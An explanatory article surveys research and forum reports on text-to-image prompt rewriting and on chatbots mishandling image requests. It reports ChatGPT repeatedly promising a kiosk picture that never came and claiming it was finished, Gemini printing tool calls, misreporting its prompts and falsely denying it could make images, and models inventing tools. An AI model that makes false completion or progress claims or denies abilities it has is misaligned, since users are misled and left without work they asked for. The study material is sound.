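Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026), in *NegT2IBench*, found the same weakness with a different method. They tested eleven versions of open image generators on 4,800 prompts, such as requests for "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". The object had to appear in the picture, so a generator could not pass by leaving out the cup. Nine of the eleven did worse with a single negative requirement than a single positive one. Average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 31.3% for colour, but hardly changed for whether two objects were near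 each other or far apart. Of all the failures to meet a positive or negative requirement, 41.5% showed exactly what the prompt had forbidden.

These tests concern the generator, and a language model that writes the prompt can avoid some of the difficulty. Gautam and colleagues found that all three open models handled opposites, such as "dirty" instead of "not clean", better than "no" or "not". FLUX.2, the best of them, scored 0.058 with opposites and 0.027 with "no" or "not". A language model could therefore serve the user better by changing their words than by passing them on. It could ask for a bare desk instead of a desk without a lamp, or describe the living room without mentioning the elephant.

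### An experiment with and without rewriting

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how automatic prompt rewriting affected people who already knew what picture they wanted. In December 2023 they recruited 2,059 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed the results of the 1,893 who met the study's conditions. Each person saw one of 15 target images and had 25 minutes to reproduce it as closely as possible, making at least ten attempts. Participants earned $4, and the most successful fifth earned another $8.

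The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three systems: the older DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3 with its usual rewriting by GPT-4, or DALL·E 3 with a hidden instruction for GPT-4 to leave the prompt unchanged. Participants did not know which system they had or that it might change their prompts. The systems processed each prompt without access to earlier attempts.

To score a prompt, the researchers generated ten pictures from it and compared each with the target using CLIP, a model that represents a picture as a long list of numbers. The score was the cosine similarity of the two lists, a and b:

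similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The result is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction and lower when the pictures have less in common. The researchers averaged the ten scores. A second measure of visual similarity led to the same conclusions.

| System | What happened to the participant's prompt | Gain in similarity over DALL·E 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DALL·E 2 | Went to the generator unchanged | – |
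| DALL·E 3, rewriting discouraged | GPT-4 still changed 59% of prompts, usually less heavily | 0.0164 |
| DALL·E 3, normal rewriting | GPT-4 rewrote it by default | 0.0069 |

Normal rewriting therefore removed more than half of the newer generator's advantage:

(0.0164 − 0.0069) / 0.0164 ≈ 58%.

The 95% confidence interval is 40% to 76%. Jahani and colleagues read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or subtly changed what the participant meant.

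The differences in similarity were small. Even the larger gain, 0.0164, was only about a fifth of a standard deviation, which many users would not have noticed. But GPT-4 changed most prompts even when told not to, so the experiment compared heavy rewriting with lighter rewriting. Turning rewriting off completely might have made a larger difference.

Participants also learned from their attempts. Those using DALL·E 3 with rewriting discouraged wrote prompts 24% longer than those using DALL·E 2. When the researchers ran the DALL·E 2 users' prompts through DALL·E 3, they found that the better generator alone accounted for about half of the total gain. The rest came from how people had adapted their prompts. Hidden rewriting probably interferes with this learning. If someone specifies the angle of a square and GPT-4 changes the sentence, the person can't easily tell from the next picture whether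 the specification helped.

The task was unusually unfavorable to automatic rewriting, because any added detail could move the picture away from a fixed target. Jahani and colleagues do not conclude that rewriting is harmful in general. Someone who asks for a posh pelican may like the yachts, but a designer trying to match an existing illustration would have to remove them.

### Errors that begin in the text

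A rewrite can also go wrong because the language model can't check it against a picture. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "a glass of water turned upside down". A language model might expand this into a fluent description of water hanging in mid-air, which is physically impossible. In another example, the user wanted an aquarium "scaled to the size of a coffee table". The picture made from the rewritten prompt contained a coffee table, which, like the elephant, had been mentioned only in passing.

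The FaithRewriter system learns to avoid such errors from examples of corrected prompts. To make an example, a language model rewrites a request using text alone, and an image generator makes a picture from the result. A second model, which can read images, compares the picture with the original request. If it finds a clear fault, it identifies the words that seem responsible and corrects the prompt. The generator then makes another picture, and the example is kept only if the fault has gone, the user's requirements remain and no new fault has appeared.

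The researchers used these examples to train a smaller language model in two stages. It first learned to produce the corrected prompts. It then learned to prefer each corrected prompt to the flawed one, by increasing the margin

log [p(corrected) / p₀(corrected)] − log [p(flawed) / p₀(flawed)],

where p is the probability that the model in training gives to a prompt and p₀ is the probability it gave before the second stage. Both prompts are long and detailed, so the model cannot succeed just by writing more. Once trained, it works from text alone and needs no trial pictures.

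Between 55% and 65% of the first rewrites led to a picture with a clear fault. Ordinary requests would probably fail less often, since the researchers concentrated on difficult ones, such as those involving counting, physical contact and hidden objects. The rewrite did not cause every fault. For example, a request for a house of cards produced a miniature wooden house both before and after the text-only rewrite. Some corrected prompts may have succeeded by luck, because the same prompt can produce a better picture on a second attempt.

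The main test used ten questions about each picture to check whether it met the original request. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, pictures made from the users' unchanged prompts scored 62.1 out of 100. The table shows how that score changed when three small language models rewrote the prompts.

| Language model | No special training | Trained on text-only rewrites | Trained with FaithRewriter |
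| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.0 | 59.1 | 63.3 |
| Hunyuan 7B | 64.2 | 66.4 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.7 | 68.8 | 74.8 |

FaithRewriter did best in every row. Three of the six text-only results were worse than no rewriting, although the paper's summary says that every rewriting method beat the original prompts. The size of the shortfall depended on the judge, and with GPT-4o as the judge, only the untrained Llama model scored below the unchanged prompts.

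Training worked better when it used pictures. When the Hunyuan model's text-only training data came from a language model that had criticised and revised its own prompts, the score rose by less than 0.2 points. Using trial pictures to guide the revisions raised it by 1.8 points. The checks and second training stage brought the total gain to about 4.5 points. The gains were smaller on two established tests of image generation, where FaithRewriter raised the overall score from 88.3 to 90.3 on one and from 0.87 to 0.89 on the other.

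In a study with 62 participants and 60 sets of pictures, Liu and colleagues also had people rank the pictures by how faithfully they followed the original request, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The average rank was 1.41 for FaithRewriter, 2.36 for text-only training, 2.68 for untrained rewriting and 3.55 for the unchanged prompts. Even untrained rewriting therefore ranked better than the unchanged prompts, which is the strongest evidence here in favour of rewriting users' prompts.

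The rewriter had a different task in the experiment by Jahani and colleagues, which may explain why the two studies' results seem to conflict. FaithRewriter's judges compared each picture with a written request, so any detail the request left open could vary. Jahani's participants had a particular picture in front of them, and their prompts described it imperfectly. A rewriter that receives only the text can help with the first task by making the request clearer to the generator, but in the second it has to guess at details that the user can already see.

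### Reading the revised prompt

OpenAI's current tool still rewrites prompts. The company's guide says that the main language model "will automatically revise your prompt for improved performance". The tool's listed options control settings such as size, quality, file format and background, but none turns rewriting off. Microsoft says that developers cannot disable or customise rewriting for DALL·E 3 on its Azure cloud service. An earlier version of Microsoft's page says that the default rewriting also steers prompts away from public figures, studios' copyrighted characters and harmful content.

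OpenAI returns the final prompt to developers in a field named revised_prompt. A developer can search this field for a word such as "elephant", check whether a name has disappeared, or show the text to the user before trying again. Microsoft's service returns the same field, but Microsoft warns that the same request can produce different rewrites, so a satisfactory check of one rewrite is little help in predicting the next picture.

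The field shows which words changed but not why. If "Kim Jong-un" has become "a political leader", a safety rule is the obvious explanation, but an added yacht or an altered background could have several causes. The check also works only if the generator received the stored prompt, which it did not in a later Gemini case. The field goes to the developer's program, which may never display it. A user who sees only the chat window can ask the language model what prompt it sent, but has to trust the answer.

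## Gemini in 2025 and 2026: code, descriptions and denials in place of pictures

Users of Google's Gemini have found that it can misreport the prompt it sent to the image generator. On Google's developer forum, they have also described Gemini replying with code, a description or a denial when they wanted a picture. These faults affected everyday requests, whereas the problem that led Google to pause the feature in February 2024 was with pictures of people.

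Gemini's pictures now come from a family of models with native image output, nicknamed Nano Banana. Google's help page *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps* tells users to click "Create image" and enter a prompt for Nano Banana 2. But a different model seems to run the conversation and call Nano Banana as a tool, since users have seen these calls on their screens.

A forum report can show that a failure happens and what it looks like, especially if the user links to the conversation. People who got their picture have little reason to post, though, so forum reports can't show how common the failure is, and controlled experiments are better for measuring that.

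### Tool calls printed as text

The most detailed report is Bowerman's *JSON Leakage When Generating Text + Image in Same Response*. When Bowerman asked Gemini 3 for a picture with accompanying text, the reply often contained the tool call, printed in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. One call gave the action as "image_generation" and the input as "A blue circle on a black background", but no picture appeared. Gemini usually acknowledged the error and apologised in its next message, then printed another call when asked to try again.

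Bowerman put the failure rate at about 75–80% and wrote that a picture usually arrived after one to five attempts. Another user in the thread also put it at 80%. A third user spent an hour trying to turn some attached images into a storyboard, using Gemini's Fast, Thinking and Pro settings, and never got a picture.

Google staff tried Bowerman's prompts and received both text and a picture. A few hours after posting, Bowerman could not reproduce the fault either, but later reproduced it in both the Android app and the web version, and Google staff said they would file a bug. In a later conversation with Bowerman, Gemini printed ten calls in a row before it produced a picture.

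A run of ten is less remarkable than it sounds. If each attempt failed 80% of the time, regardless of what had happened before, the chance of ten failures in a row would be

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107,

or about 11%. With a failure rate of 75%, it would be about 6%. Somebody who met the fault in many conversations could expect to see a run like this eventually.

However, attempts in the same conversation are probably not independent. A language model writes each reply as a continuation of everything before it, including its own earlier replies. A printed call therefore becomes an example of how to answer a request for a picture, which makes another printed call more likely. Suppose the first attempt fails only half the time, but the failure rate after any failure is 90%. These figures are invented, but they give a chance of ten failures in a row of

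0.5 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.19.

A system that usually works better on the first attempt can therefore produce more of these long runs.

Repeated failures also make the overall rate hard to interpret. If nine out of ten conversations produce a picture immediately and the other prints ten calls before producing one, half of the 20 attempts have failed, but only one conversation in ten had a problem. Bowerman does not say whether the 75–80% includes retries.

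If earlier calls make later ones more likely, starting a new chat should help. A user who posted in the thread four months later reported that it sometimes did, but the fault always came back. This fits the explanation, but also fits a fault that comes and goes for unrelated reasons.

### Where the call may have gone wrong

Bowerman suspected that Gemini wrote prose and a tool call in the same reply, and that the harness failed to separate them and so displayed the call instead of running it. Visual ChatGPT's harness had a similar weakness.

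This is an inference from the outside, and some of Bowerman's own examples don't fit it well, because Gemini also printed calls with no accompanying text. Bowerman later suggested that the fault occurred when the decision to make a picture came only after Gemini had started to process the message. In one case, Gemini printed a call when asked "Did you follow my instructions?"

The model may instead have written the call as ordinary text, without whatever marks a real call. In that case, the harness worked correctly when it displayed the text. A user can't tell these explanations apart because both produce the same result on the screen.

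Developers who used Gemini in their own programs encountered a broader version of the problem. *Gemini responds with structured / JSON-like output only when Function Calling is enabled* reports that around 22 December 2025, Gemini 3 models with access to tools began writing even ordinary answers in JSON. One developer asked for "PURE TEXT" and received text inside a JSON string. Some developers fixed the problem by removing a setting that let the model choose when to use a tool, but others still received text that looked like tool calls.

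The developers used several different software libraries, so a bug in one library could not explain all the reports. Google reproduced the fault and began looking for the change that caused it. Later in the same thread, Google staff described the problem as "fully resolved", but one developer reported a variant in March 2026.

That thread is not about pictures, and Bowerman may have met a separate fault. But the two could be related, because Google staff first replied to Bowerman by mentioning a recent problem, already fixed, in which Gemini had answered in JSON instead of ordinary language.

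A printed call can also mean that the model has no image tool. In *Image generation with AI Studio paywalled now?*, berryberry describes asking Gemini 3 Pro for a banana wearing a costume in AI Studio, Google's website for trying out its models, with the Image option selected. Gemini replied with a call to "imggen" that described a banana dressed as a superhero, but no picture appeared.

Google staff reproduced this and reported it as a bug. The company later replied that Gemini 3 Pro was not designed for image generation and recommended other models. Gemini had most likely called a tool that did not exist, perhaps because the Image option implied that there was one. berryberry had also seen replies in AI Studio that said the model was text-only. Those replies were probably true, and they were more useful than a detailed prompt that produced no image.

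Another AI Studio user reported, in *Mage Generation tool outputting empty links/placeholders in chat interface*, that image calls had produced only empty links or white boxes for 48 hours. The report does not give enough detail to tell whether Gemini invented the links or the website failed to display real pictures.

### A goose described as mushrooms

One user asked Gemini 3 for a picture on a topic of its choice, and it produced a picture of a goose. When the user then asked it to describe the picture from the prompt it had sent to the image generator, Gemini described bioluminescent mushrooms.

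The user's explanation is that Gemini writes several draft prompts, sends one to the generator and stores a different one in the conversation. The mismatch was very likely with open-ended requests and less likely with detailed ones, which fits this explanation because drafts for "a blue circle on a black background" would all be similar.

Alternatively, the conversation may not have contained any usable prompt, and Gemini may have made up the mushrooms when the user asked. If the same question were put to several copies of the conversation, the answers should mention mushrooms each time if the prompt was stored, but would probably vary if Gemini was inventing them. Only Google could check directly what it had stored and sent.

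If Gemini invented the prompt, it presented the invention as fact. If the stored prompt was wrong, Gemini's answer matched its records but still misled the user. Storing the right prompt would fix that second problem, but training the model to be more honest would not.

A related report describes a fault that also affects the visual check that should catch this mistake. The user asked Gemini for a red square, then a blue circle, and then asked it to look at the second picture, but it described the red square. In the user's tests, the tool for viewing a single generated picture always returned the first one in the conversation. The tool worked for uploaded pictures, so the only dependable solution was to download each new picture and upload it again.

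Gemini could also see a generated picture correctly if the same reply contained text, but those were the replies in which it often printed the tool call. One person appears to have reported the printed calls, the mushrooms and the faulty visual check, so the three reports aren't independent. The instructions for reproducing them are simple enough for others to test.

### A picture that Gemini could not show

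In *Gemini failed to display the reault and asked me to use Microsoft*, Adel_H describes uploading a photo and asking Gemini for new images based on it. No image appeared. Gemini said it could not show the image and offered "a detailed description of the image I created". It suggested using the description as a prompt in another image generator, such as Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, which it said was free.

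This is a partly disclosed substitution. Adel_H knew that there was no picture to see, but not whether Gemini had made one. Gemini's statement that it had created the picture could be true if a filter had blocked the finished image. If the generator had never run, the statement was a false completion claim, and the "detailed description" was only a plan for a picture.

A Google staff member replied that Gemini sometimes can't display images because of "safety or technical limits" and recommended taking the prompt to Bing Image Creator or a similar tool. It is unclear from the reply which limit applied or whether an image existed. Adel_H also wanted images based on a particular photo, and a written description could preserve the general scene but not everything in the original.

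### Denials with image mode selected

In early December 2025, a user with a newly activated Pro plan asked Gemini to "Create a promotional DM", apparently a flyer, for a food festival. BearBaby reports in *Using Gemini Nano Banana AI to generate an image* that image mode was on, but Gemini replied that it was "an AI text model" and could not produce an image file. It offered a layout, some wording and guidance for a designer instead. The same thing happened several times on 2 and 3 December.

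The request was somewhat ambiguous because it never mentioned a picture, and a language model could reasonably read it as a request for promotional text. Google's help page recommends starting an image prompt with a word such as "draw", "generate" or "create", which BearBaby did, but "create" can also refer to text. Selecting the image mode should have removed the ambiguity.

Gemini denied that it could make an image file, so it had not simply misread BearBaby's request as one for text. The denial was false if the image tool was working. If a fault had disconnected the tool, the denial was true at that moment, but Gemini gave the wrong reason.

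BearBaby later asked Gemini about the problem and took its reply as an admission of "a serious structural failure of the system". The reply adds little to the evidence, because nothing in the report suggests that Gemini could inspect Google's service, and a language model can easily agree with an angry user without any information about what went wrong.

### Pictures in reply to questions

Some users had the opposite problem. One asked how Gemini had interpreted a request, to word the next one better. Gemini treated the question as another image request and produced the same wrong picture again. The user had to type "RESPOND IN TEXT ONLY" to get an answer.

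An unwanted call to the image generator is usually less serious than a false denial, because the user can see what happened and isn't told anything untrue. But here it prevented the user from finding out why the picture was wrong. The call made after Bowerman asked "Did you follow my instructions?" may have had the same cause. If that call had worked, Bowerman would have received a new picture instead of an answer.

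A product that forces an image call whenever image mode is on would behave this way. But the user does not say whether that mode was selected, and BearBaby's experience suggests that selecting it does not guarantee a call. The language model may instead have misjudged the message.

### Native image models that return only text

Native image output should prevent printed tool calls and mismatched prompts, but a model that has it sometimes produces only text.

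According to Google Cloud's *Gemini image generation limitations*, a model may return only text if the prompt is ambiguous. It may also draw the text as part of an image, stop before finishing or produce the wrong number of images. Google advises developers to ask for images explicitly, for example by adding "provide images as you go along".

In *Image generation API hits sometimes return text only*, a developer describes sending text and an image to Nano Banana Pro or Nano Banana 2 and expecting both in return. The text always arrived, but in "maybe 50%" of cases there was no image. The service returned no error or message that it was busy or that the developer had reached a usage limit. The estimate is rough, and the post includes no prompts, so ambiguous wording could account for some of the failures.

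A program can easily miss these unsignalled failures. Google Cloud's *Generate images with Gemini* has sample programs that request a picture of the Eiffel Tower with fireworks. The service returns text and images as separate parts. Each program prints the text and saves any image it finds, but none checks that there was one. The Java version ends by printing "Content written to:" and a file name even if it has written nothing, so a false completion claim can come from an ordinary program rather than the language model.

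The model's text can also be misleading. In some of Google's examples, it begins "I will generate an image of the Eiffel Tower at night", and in another it begins "Here is the Eiffel Tower". If the picture is missing, the model hasn't done what it said it would in the first case, and has made a false statement in the second.

Developers can protect against this by counting the images in each response and trying again if there are none. At a failure rate of 50%, three independent attempts would all fail only

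0.5³ = 12.5%

of the time. Independence is a safer assumption here than in a chat, because the program can send the original request again without the failed reply. Blocked requests are an exception, and a program may not recognise them. Google says that a response declining to make an unsafe image carries the finish code STOP. Successful responses normally end with the same code, so the program would have to read the text to learn why there was no picture.

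### ChatGPT and the picture that was always on its way

ChatGPT users have reported a more drawn-out failure, in which the model promises to deliver a picture later. The fullest example is a transcript in *Human behavior of misguide or cheating in ChatGPT?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. The user was buying a food kiosk and uploaded pictures of it. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, agreed to show it with new signs and colours, a realistic rotisserie and a Taj Mahal backdrop.

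ChatGPT told the user to come back later. Ten minutes after that, it said it hadn't started, then estimated the work would take "a few hours to a day". It repeatedly promised an update within an hour or two. When the user asked whether the system was broken, it replied that there was "no issue with the tools".

After about a day, the user wrote, "Am sure now its done and you are waiting for me". ChatGPT agreed that the design was ready. It listed the finished features with tick marks and said several times that it was uploading the picture. When the user insisted on seeing it, ChatGPT said it could not create or upload image files.

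The transcript contains no sign of an image call, although other functions were working, since it includes notices that ChatGPT had updated its memory. The failure therefore seems to have occurred at the first step, when the model should have either called the image generator or explained what it could not do. The final admission may also have been inaccurate. ChatGPT may have been unable to edit the uploaded kiosk picture, but if its usual image tool was available, it could still have made a new picture from a description.

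The user's messages probably helped keep the story going. A human designer who had accepted the job would give progress reports, and each report made the next more plausible. ChatGPT claimed the design was finished only after the user had suggested it. Another forum member recommended starting a new chat, because ChatGPT was more likely to repeat its earlier answers while they remained in the conversation. Gemini's runs of printed calls may have lasted longer for the same reason.

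In *Feedback & Suggestions Regarding Long Render Delays in Image Generation*, another user had been waiting 4 days and 20 hours for a picture. ChatGPT had said that the request needed a special internal tool and was still queued. The user believed this and asked OpenAI to add progress indicators and notifications. When other forum members explained that ChatGPT had no such queue and did not make pictures in the background, the user asked whether it had been lying the whole time.

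OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, defines one kind of lying as making "intentionally untrue statements". The transcripts do not show whether ChatGPT's statements were intentional in any meaningful sense. But the *Model Spec* also says models should be forthright about their capabilities and actions, and ChatGPT clearly was not in the kiosk conversation.

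A picture can be missing even when the model did call the generator. In *Feedback*, Bowers, a retired developer, describes receiving a stream of messages such as "Here comes your X…", sometimes with nothing after them. Bowers suspected that a task had failed or got lost and that the messages were filling the time. That failure would come at a later step than a failure to call the generator, but users can't see whether a task is running, so the two would look much the same to them.

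The problem also occurs outside image generation. In TechRadar's *I can’t actually keep working on a long, manual task like this*, a journalist describes asking ChatGPT to turn nine photos of printed tables into a spreadsheet. An hour later, it said the job would take another two or three hours. The next day, it admitted it could not work between messages, but also falsely claimed that the journalist's question about timing had "paused the build", when there had been no build to pause.

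OpenAI appears to have tried to stop these promises. According to an unofficial copy of its instructions from March 2026, ChatGPT cannot work in the background and must never ask users to wait for a result, except for scheduled tasks, which use a separate tool. The copy may not be authentic, and it does not show how often the model follows these instructions.

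## Models with no image tool that are asked to draw

Gemini and ChatGPT normally have an image tool, so when one of them claimed or denied making a picture, users could seldom tell whether the statement was true. Such statements are easier to judge when they come from a text-output model with no image tool. That model can't deliver a picture, apart from simple ones it draws by writing code, so "I can't create images" is an accurate reply and any claim to have used an image generator is false.

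Researchers have mostly studied these drawing requests as part of a wider problem, requests that a language model cannot fulfill. Their results rarely separate requests for images from other requests, such as booking a flight, and many come from old or small models.

### What the user is led to believe

Suppose a user writes "Draw me a cat" to a model with no image tool. The table lists five possible replies and what the user is likely to believe after reading each one.

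| Reply | What the user will probably believe | Is it true? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I can't make pictures here." | No picture is coming | Yes |
| "I can't make pictures here, but you could paste this prompt into an image generator." | No picture is coming, but the prompt may help to get one | Yes, if the prompt is usable |
| A description of a ginger cat on a windowsill, with no comment | The model misunderstood, or preferred to answer in words | Probably not |
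| A link to a file called cat.png, which does not exist | A picture exists and the link leads to it | No |
| "Here's your cat!" | A picture exists, but something stopped it from appearing | No |

The first two replies are equally honest, but the second is more useful. *HonestLLM* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) scored replies to impossible requests on how well they explained the limitation and guided the user, and gave less weight to whether they offered a solution. On that scale, a reply that sends the user to an image generator should score higher than a bare refusal.

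The unexplained description contains no false statement, and the user can see that there is no picture. But the user doesn't learn that asking again won't help, and may spend several messages rewording the request. The invented link and the false completion claim do more harm because they suggest a technical fault. The user may refresh the page or wait, as one ChatGPT user did for almost five days. If the model is working unattended on a long task, nobody may notice that the picture is missing.

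### Recognising an impossible task and declining it

Zhang, Xu and Cai (2024), in *Defining Boundaries*, created the Infeasible Benchmark to test whether language models can tell which tasks they cannot do. It has 1,850 possible tasks and 1,898 impossible ones. The impossible tasks fall into four types of similar size: those that require physical action, such as changing a car tyre; access to other software, such as booking a flight; input or output other than text, such as a drawing; or self-awareness, such as describing a time when the model surprised people. GPT-4 wrote the tasks from handmade examples, and the researchers removed duplicates and unclear items.

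In the simplest test, the researchers showed a model each task and asked how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that the task was feasible. The model did not attempt the task. The researchers measured how well the ratings separated possible tasks from impossible ones with a statistic called AUROC. If we pick one task of each kind at random, AUROC is the chance that the possible one has the higher rating, with ties counting as half:

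AUROC = P(possible task rated higher) + ½ P(equal ratings).

Random ratings would score 0.5 and perfect separation would score 1. GPT-4 scored 0.965, ahead of Llama 2 70B at 0.927, PaLM 2 at 0.913 and GPT-3.5 at 0.858. GPT-4 was no worse at judging whether a task was possible after attempting it, scoring 0.967. It may have had an advantage because it had written the tasks, but it still scored 0.941 on 400 tasks written by GPT-3.5.

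Zhang and colleagues also gave models impossible requests from a different test set, part of the earlier TrustLLM study, without asking whether the requests were feasible. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 each refused only about 58% of them, and the chat version of Llama 2 7B refused 21%.

The AUROC of 96.5% and the refusal rate of 58% come from different models and different tasks, so they don't show how often GPT-4 recognised that a task was impossible but attempted it anyway. AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it isn't the share of tasks that a model recognises. A model that rated every possible task at 95 and every impossible one at 80 would have a perfect AUROC of 1, but it would never refuse if it attempted everything it rated above 50.

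The contrast still matters because people who want a picture of a cat ask for one without first asking whether the model can draw. A model may correctly say that it can't draw when asked directly, but not take this into account when asked for a picture. A developer could have the harness ask the model whether a request is feasible before letting it respond.

The 58% is also an approximate measure of honesty. The researchers counted refusals by searching for words that signal an apology, a denial or a decision not to answer. This could count "Sorry for the wait, here's your cat!" as a refusal and miss "Any image generator can draw this from the prompt below". The figure also covers several kinds of impossible request, so we cannot tell how often GPT-4o would have admitted it couldn't draw.

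### Pictures that the model never received

Gao and colleagues tested nine models on 930 requests that language models without tools cannot properly fulfil. One of their six categories, "modality mismatch", covers images, audio and video. They calculated the share of replies that were honest:

honesty rate = honest replies / (honest replies + dishonest replies).

They also tried a method that needs no extra training. The model first lists what is confusing about the request. It then uses that list to revise its original answer, with instructions to disclose its limitations and remain helpful. The table shows results in the modality mismatch category for six of the models.

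| Model | Original answer | Revised answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 91.3% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.9% | 93.7% |
| ChatGPT | 58.9% | 74.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47.2% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.5% | 66.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 33.9% | 52.0% |

All six improved, which fits the results from the Infeasible Benchmark. The models were better at reporting a limitation when something prompted them to consider it. The method adds about 174 tokens (short pieces of text) per request, which is fairly few.

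These rates mostly cover requests to read pictures rather than make them. Gao and colleagues define the category as requests to process non-text data, and their example asks the model to judge the emotions of people in a photo. One dishonest reply described a crowd's mood as excited and nervous. A model could correctly point out that it had received no photo and still claim to have drawn a cat. A language model judged which replies were honest. When Gao and colleagues checked GPT-4 as a judge, it agreed with people 91% of the time, but on which of two answers was better, not on whether a reply was honest.

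### Instructions to use a tool that does not exist

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *The Reasoning Trap*. They chose 296 tools for tasks such as web search, transport and finance, and wrote requests that a model could fulfil only with the right tool. In one version, the user names the tool, such as get_restaurant_address for finding a restaurant's address, but the model has no tools. In the other, the user describes the task without naming a tool, and the model has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A language model then checked each reply for invented tools or misuse of the irrelevant one.

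The researchers tested whether reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, makes this problem worse. For two older models, they compared the standard version with one trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The two Qwen3 models have a thinking mode that can be turned on or off. The table shows how often each model failed.

| Model | No tool: standard | No tool: reasoning | Irrelevant tool: standard | Irrelevant tool: reasoning |
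| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8% | 74.3% | 54.7% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 5.4% | 36.2% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1% | 8.8% | 46.6% | 50.7% |

Reasoning raised the failure rate in every comparison, but by widely varying amounts. When Qwen3-8B had no tools, turning on its thinking mode added only about four failures in 296 requests. The difference between model generations was much larger.

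Yin and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train Qwen2.5-7B on tool tasks. Its failure rate when it had no tools rose from 34.8% to 41.4% after training to call tools directly, and to 90.2% after training to think before acting. Training on mathematics problems, which involved no tools, also increased the failures.

A general decline in instruction-following does not explain the jump to 90.2%, since the model's score on a basic test of that ability fell only from 62.4 to 59.8. Its score on a test of tool use rose from 13.6 to 23.5. But the model that had to think learned its training task much better, with its reward rising from 0.22 to 0.45, compared with 0.28 for the model that called tools directly. Some of the extra failures may therefore have come from more successful training in tool use rather than from the thinking itself.

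A request that names a tool strongly implies that the tool exists, as the Image option in AI Studio may have done for Gemini 3 Pro. "Draw me a cat" implies this less strongly, and many assistants that can't make pictures have other tools. The test with an irrelevant tool is closer to that situation, and even the Qwen3 models often failed it. But this test may be too strict for some picture requests, since many users would be satisfied if a model with only a search tool found a photo of a cat and clearly said where it came from.

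### Offers to do something impossible

A model can also claim an ability that nobody has asked about. It might look up tomorrow's weather, report it correctly and then offer to draw the forecast, although it has no image tool. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) calls this error "Missing Tool". It covers any reference to an action or capability that none of the available tools can supply, including offers and claims of completed work. If the user accepts such an offer, the model has to admit that it can't do the task or pretend that it has.

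ToolHACE is a collection of 48,741 examples for training and testing software that detects errors in replies written after a tool call. Most of its 6,452 Missing Tool examples were made by adding a sentence to a correct reply. At first, 99% of these ended with a question beginning "Would you like", so a detector could have succeeded just by looking for that phrase. The researchers varied the wording and added similar offers to correct examples, along with the tools needed to carry them out, so a detector has to compare the offer with the list of tools.

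The Missing Tool error also occurs naturally. Four open models, most of them small, wrote 9,163 replies to ordinary tool results. The researchers classed 2,155 of these replies as faulty, and about 500 of the faulty replies (23.3%) were Missing Tool errors.

General-purpose models were not very good at spotting the error. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 59.4 out of 100 for identifying these replies, compared with 94.8 for a small Qwen3.5 model trained on ToolHACE. The trained model had an advantage because its training and test examples came from the same process. Still, the result suggests that a developer could use a small, inexpensive model to check replies for false offers.

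### How a model learns to say that it cannot draw

Much of what a language model says about itself comes from example conversations used in training, and it does not normally find out what it can do by trying. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) collected 8,650 refusals from public datasets of such conversations and sorted them by reason. They separated requests that a model should not fulfil, for example because the result would be illegal, from those it cannot fulfil. The first example under "Modalities", one of the "cannot" categories, is a model that declines to generate an image because it lacks the ability.

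More than half of the refusals, 4,894, came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with many different chatbots. Another 884 came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users shared. A model trained on such data learns how other assistants described themselves, even if those descriptions don't fit it. Leading developers keep most of their training data private, so outsiders can't tell how many such examples it contains.

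Von Recum and colleagues describe an assistant as a function

f(S, I) → O,

where S is the developer's instructions, I is the conversation so far and O is the reply. The right reply to "Draw me a cat" depends on S, because that is where a developer would usually say which tools are available. But most public datasets leave out S. If every example pairs a request for a picture with "I can't create images", the model can learn to give that reply whenever someone asks for a picture. The rule works for all the examples and fails when a developer connects an image tool. Gemini's false denials may have started this way, although the forum reports cannot confirm it.

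The opposite error could have a similar origin. When somebody copies a ChatGPT conversation as plain text, the copy keeps the words "Here's your cat!" but may lose the picture and the tool call. A model trained on the copy would learn from an example in which the assistant seems to meet a request for a picture just by announcing it.

Zhang and colleagues showed that training examples can strongly affect how often a model refuses impossible requests. After ordinary training, Llama 2 7B refused 13% of them. The researchers then took the training examples that seemed beyond the model's ability, about 7.5% of the total, and replaced their answers with refusals, which raised the refusal rate to 73.5%. Adding new refusal examples while keeping the old answers raised it only to 17.5%, probably because the old answers still taught the model to attempt impossible tasks.

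With GPT-4o as the judge, answers from the model trained with the successful method beat those of a reference model 44% of the time, down from 55% with ordinary training. The model also refused slightly more of the tasks that were possible, 8.1%, up from 7.0%.

Developers also have good reason to reduce refusals. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, tested models on harmless requests containing alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about weeds. Most models refused fewer than 5% outright, which the researchers considered a clear improvement on the previous year. But training that discourages every kind of refusal could also make a model less likely to admit that it has no image tool. Refusals can also be ambiguous, because "I can't create that image" could mean that the model has no image tool or that the subject is forbidden.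 A user who assumes the subject is forbidden may try a different one instead of switching to a program that can make images.

Training examples need to show the same request with and without a tool if the model is to avoid both false denials and false claims of completion. Yin and colleagues did this with the model that had failed 90.2% of the time. They trained it to prefer admitting that a tool was missing over inventing a result, and to prefer calling an available tool correctly over evasively refusing. The failure rate fell to 55.8%, but the model's reward on ordinary tool tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34. A model trained this way on image requests might make fewer false claims to have drawn a picture, but it might also produce fewer pictures when it does have the tool.

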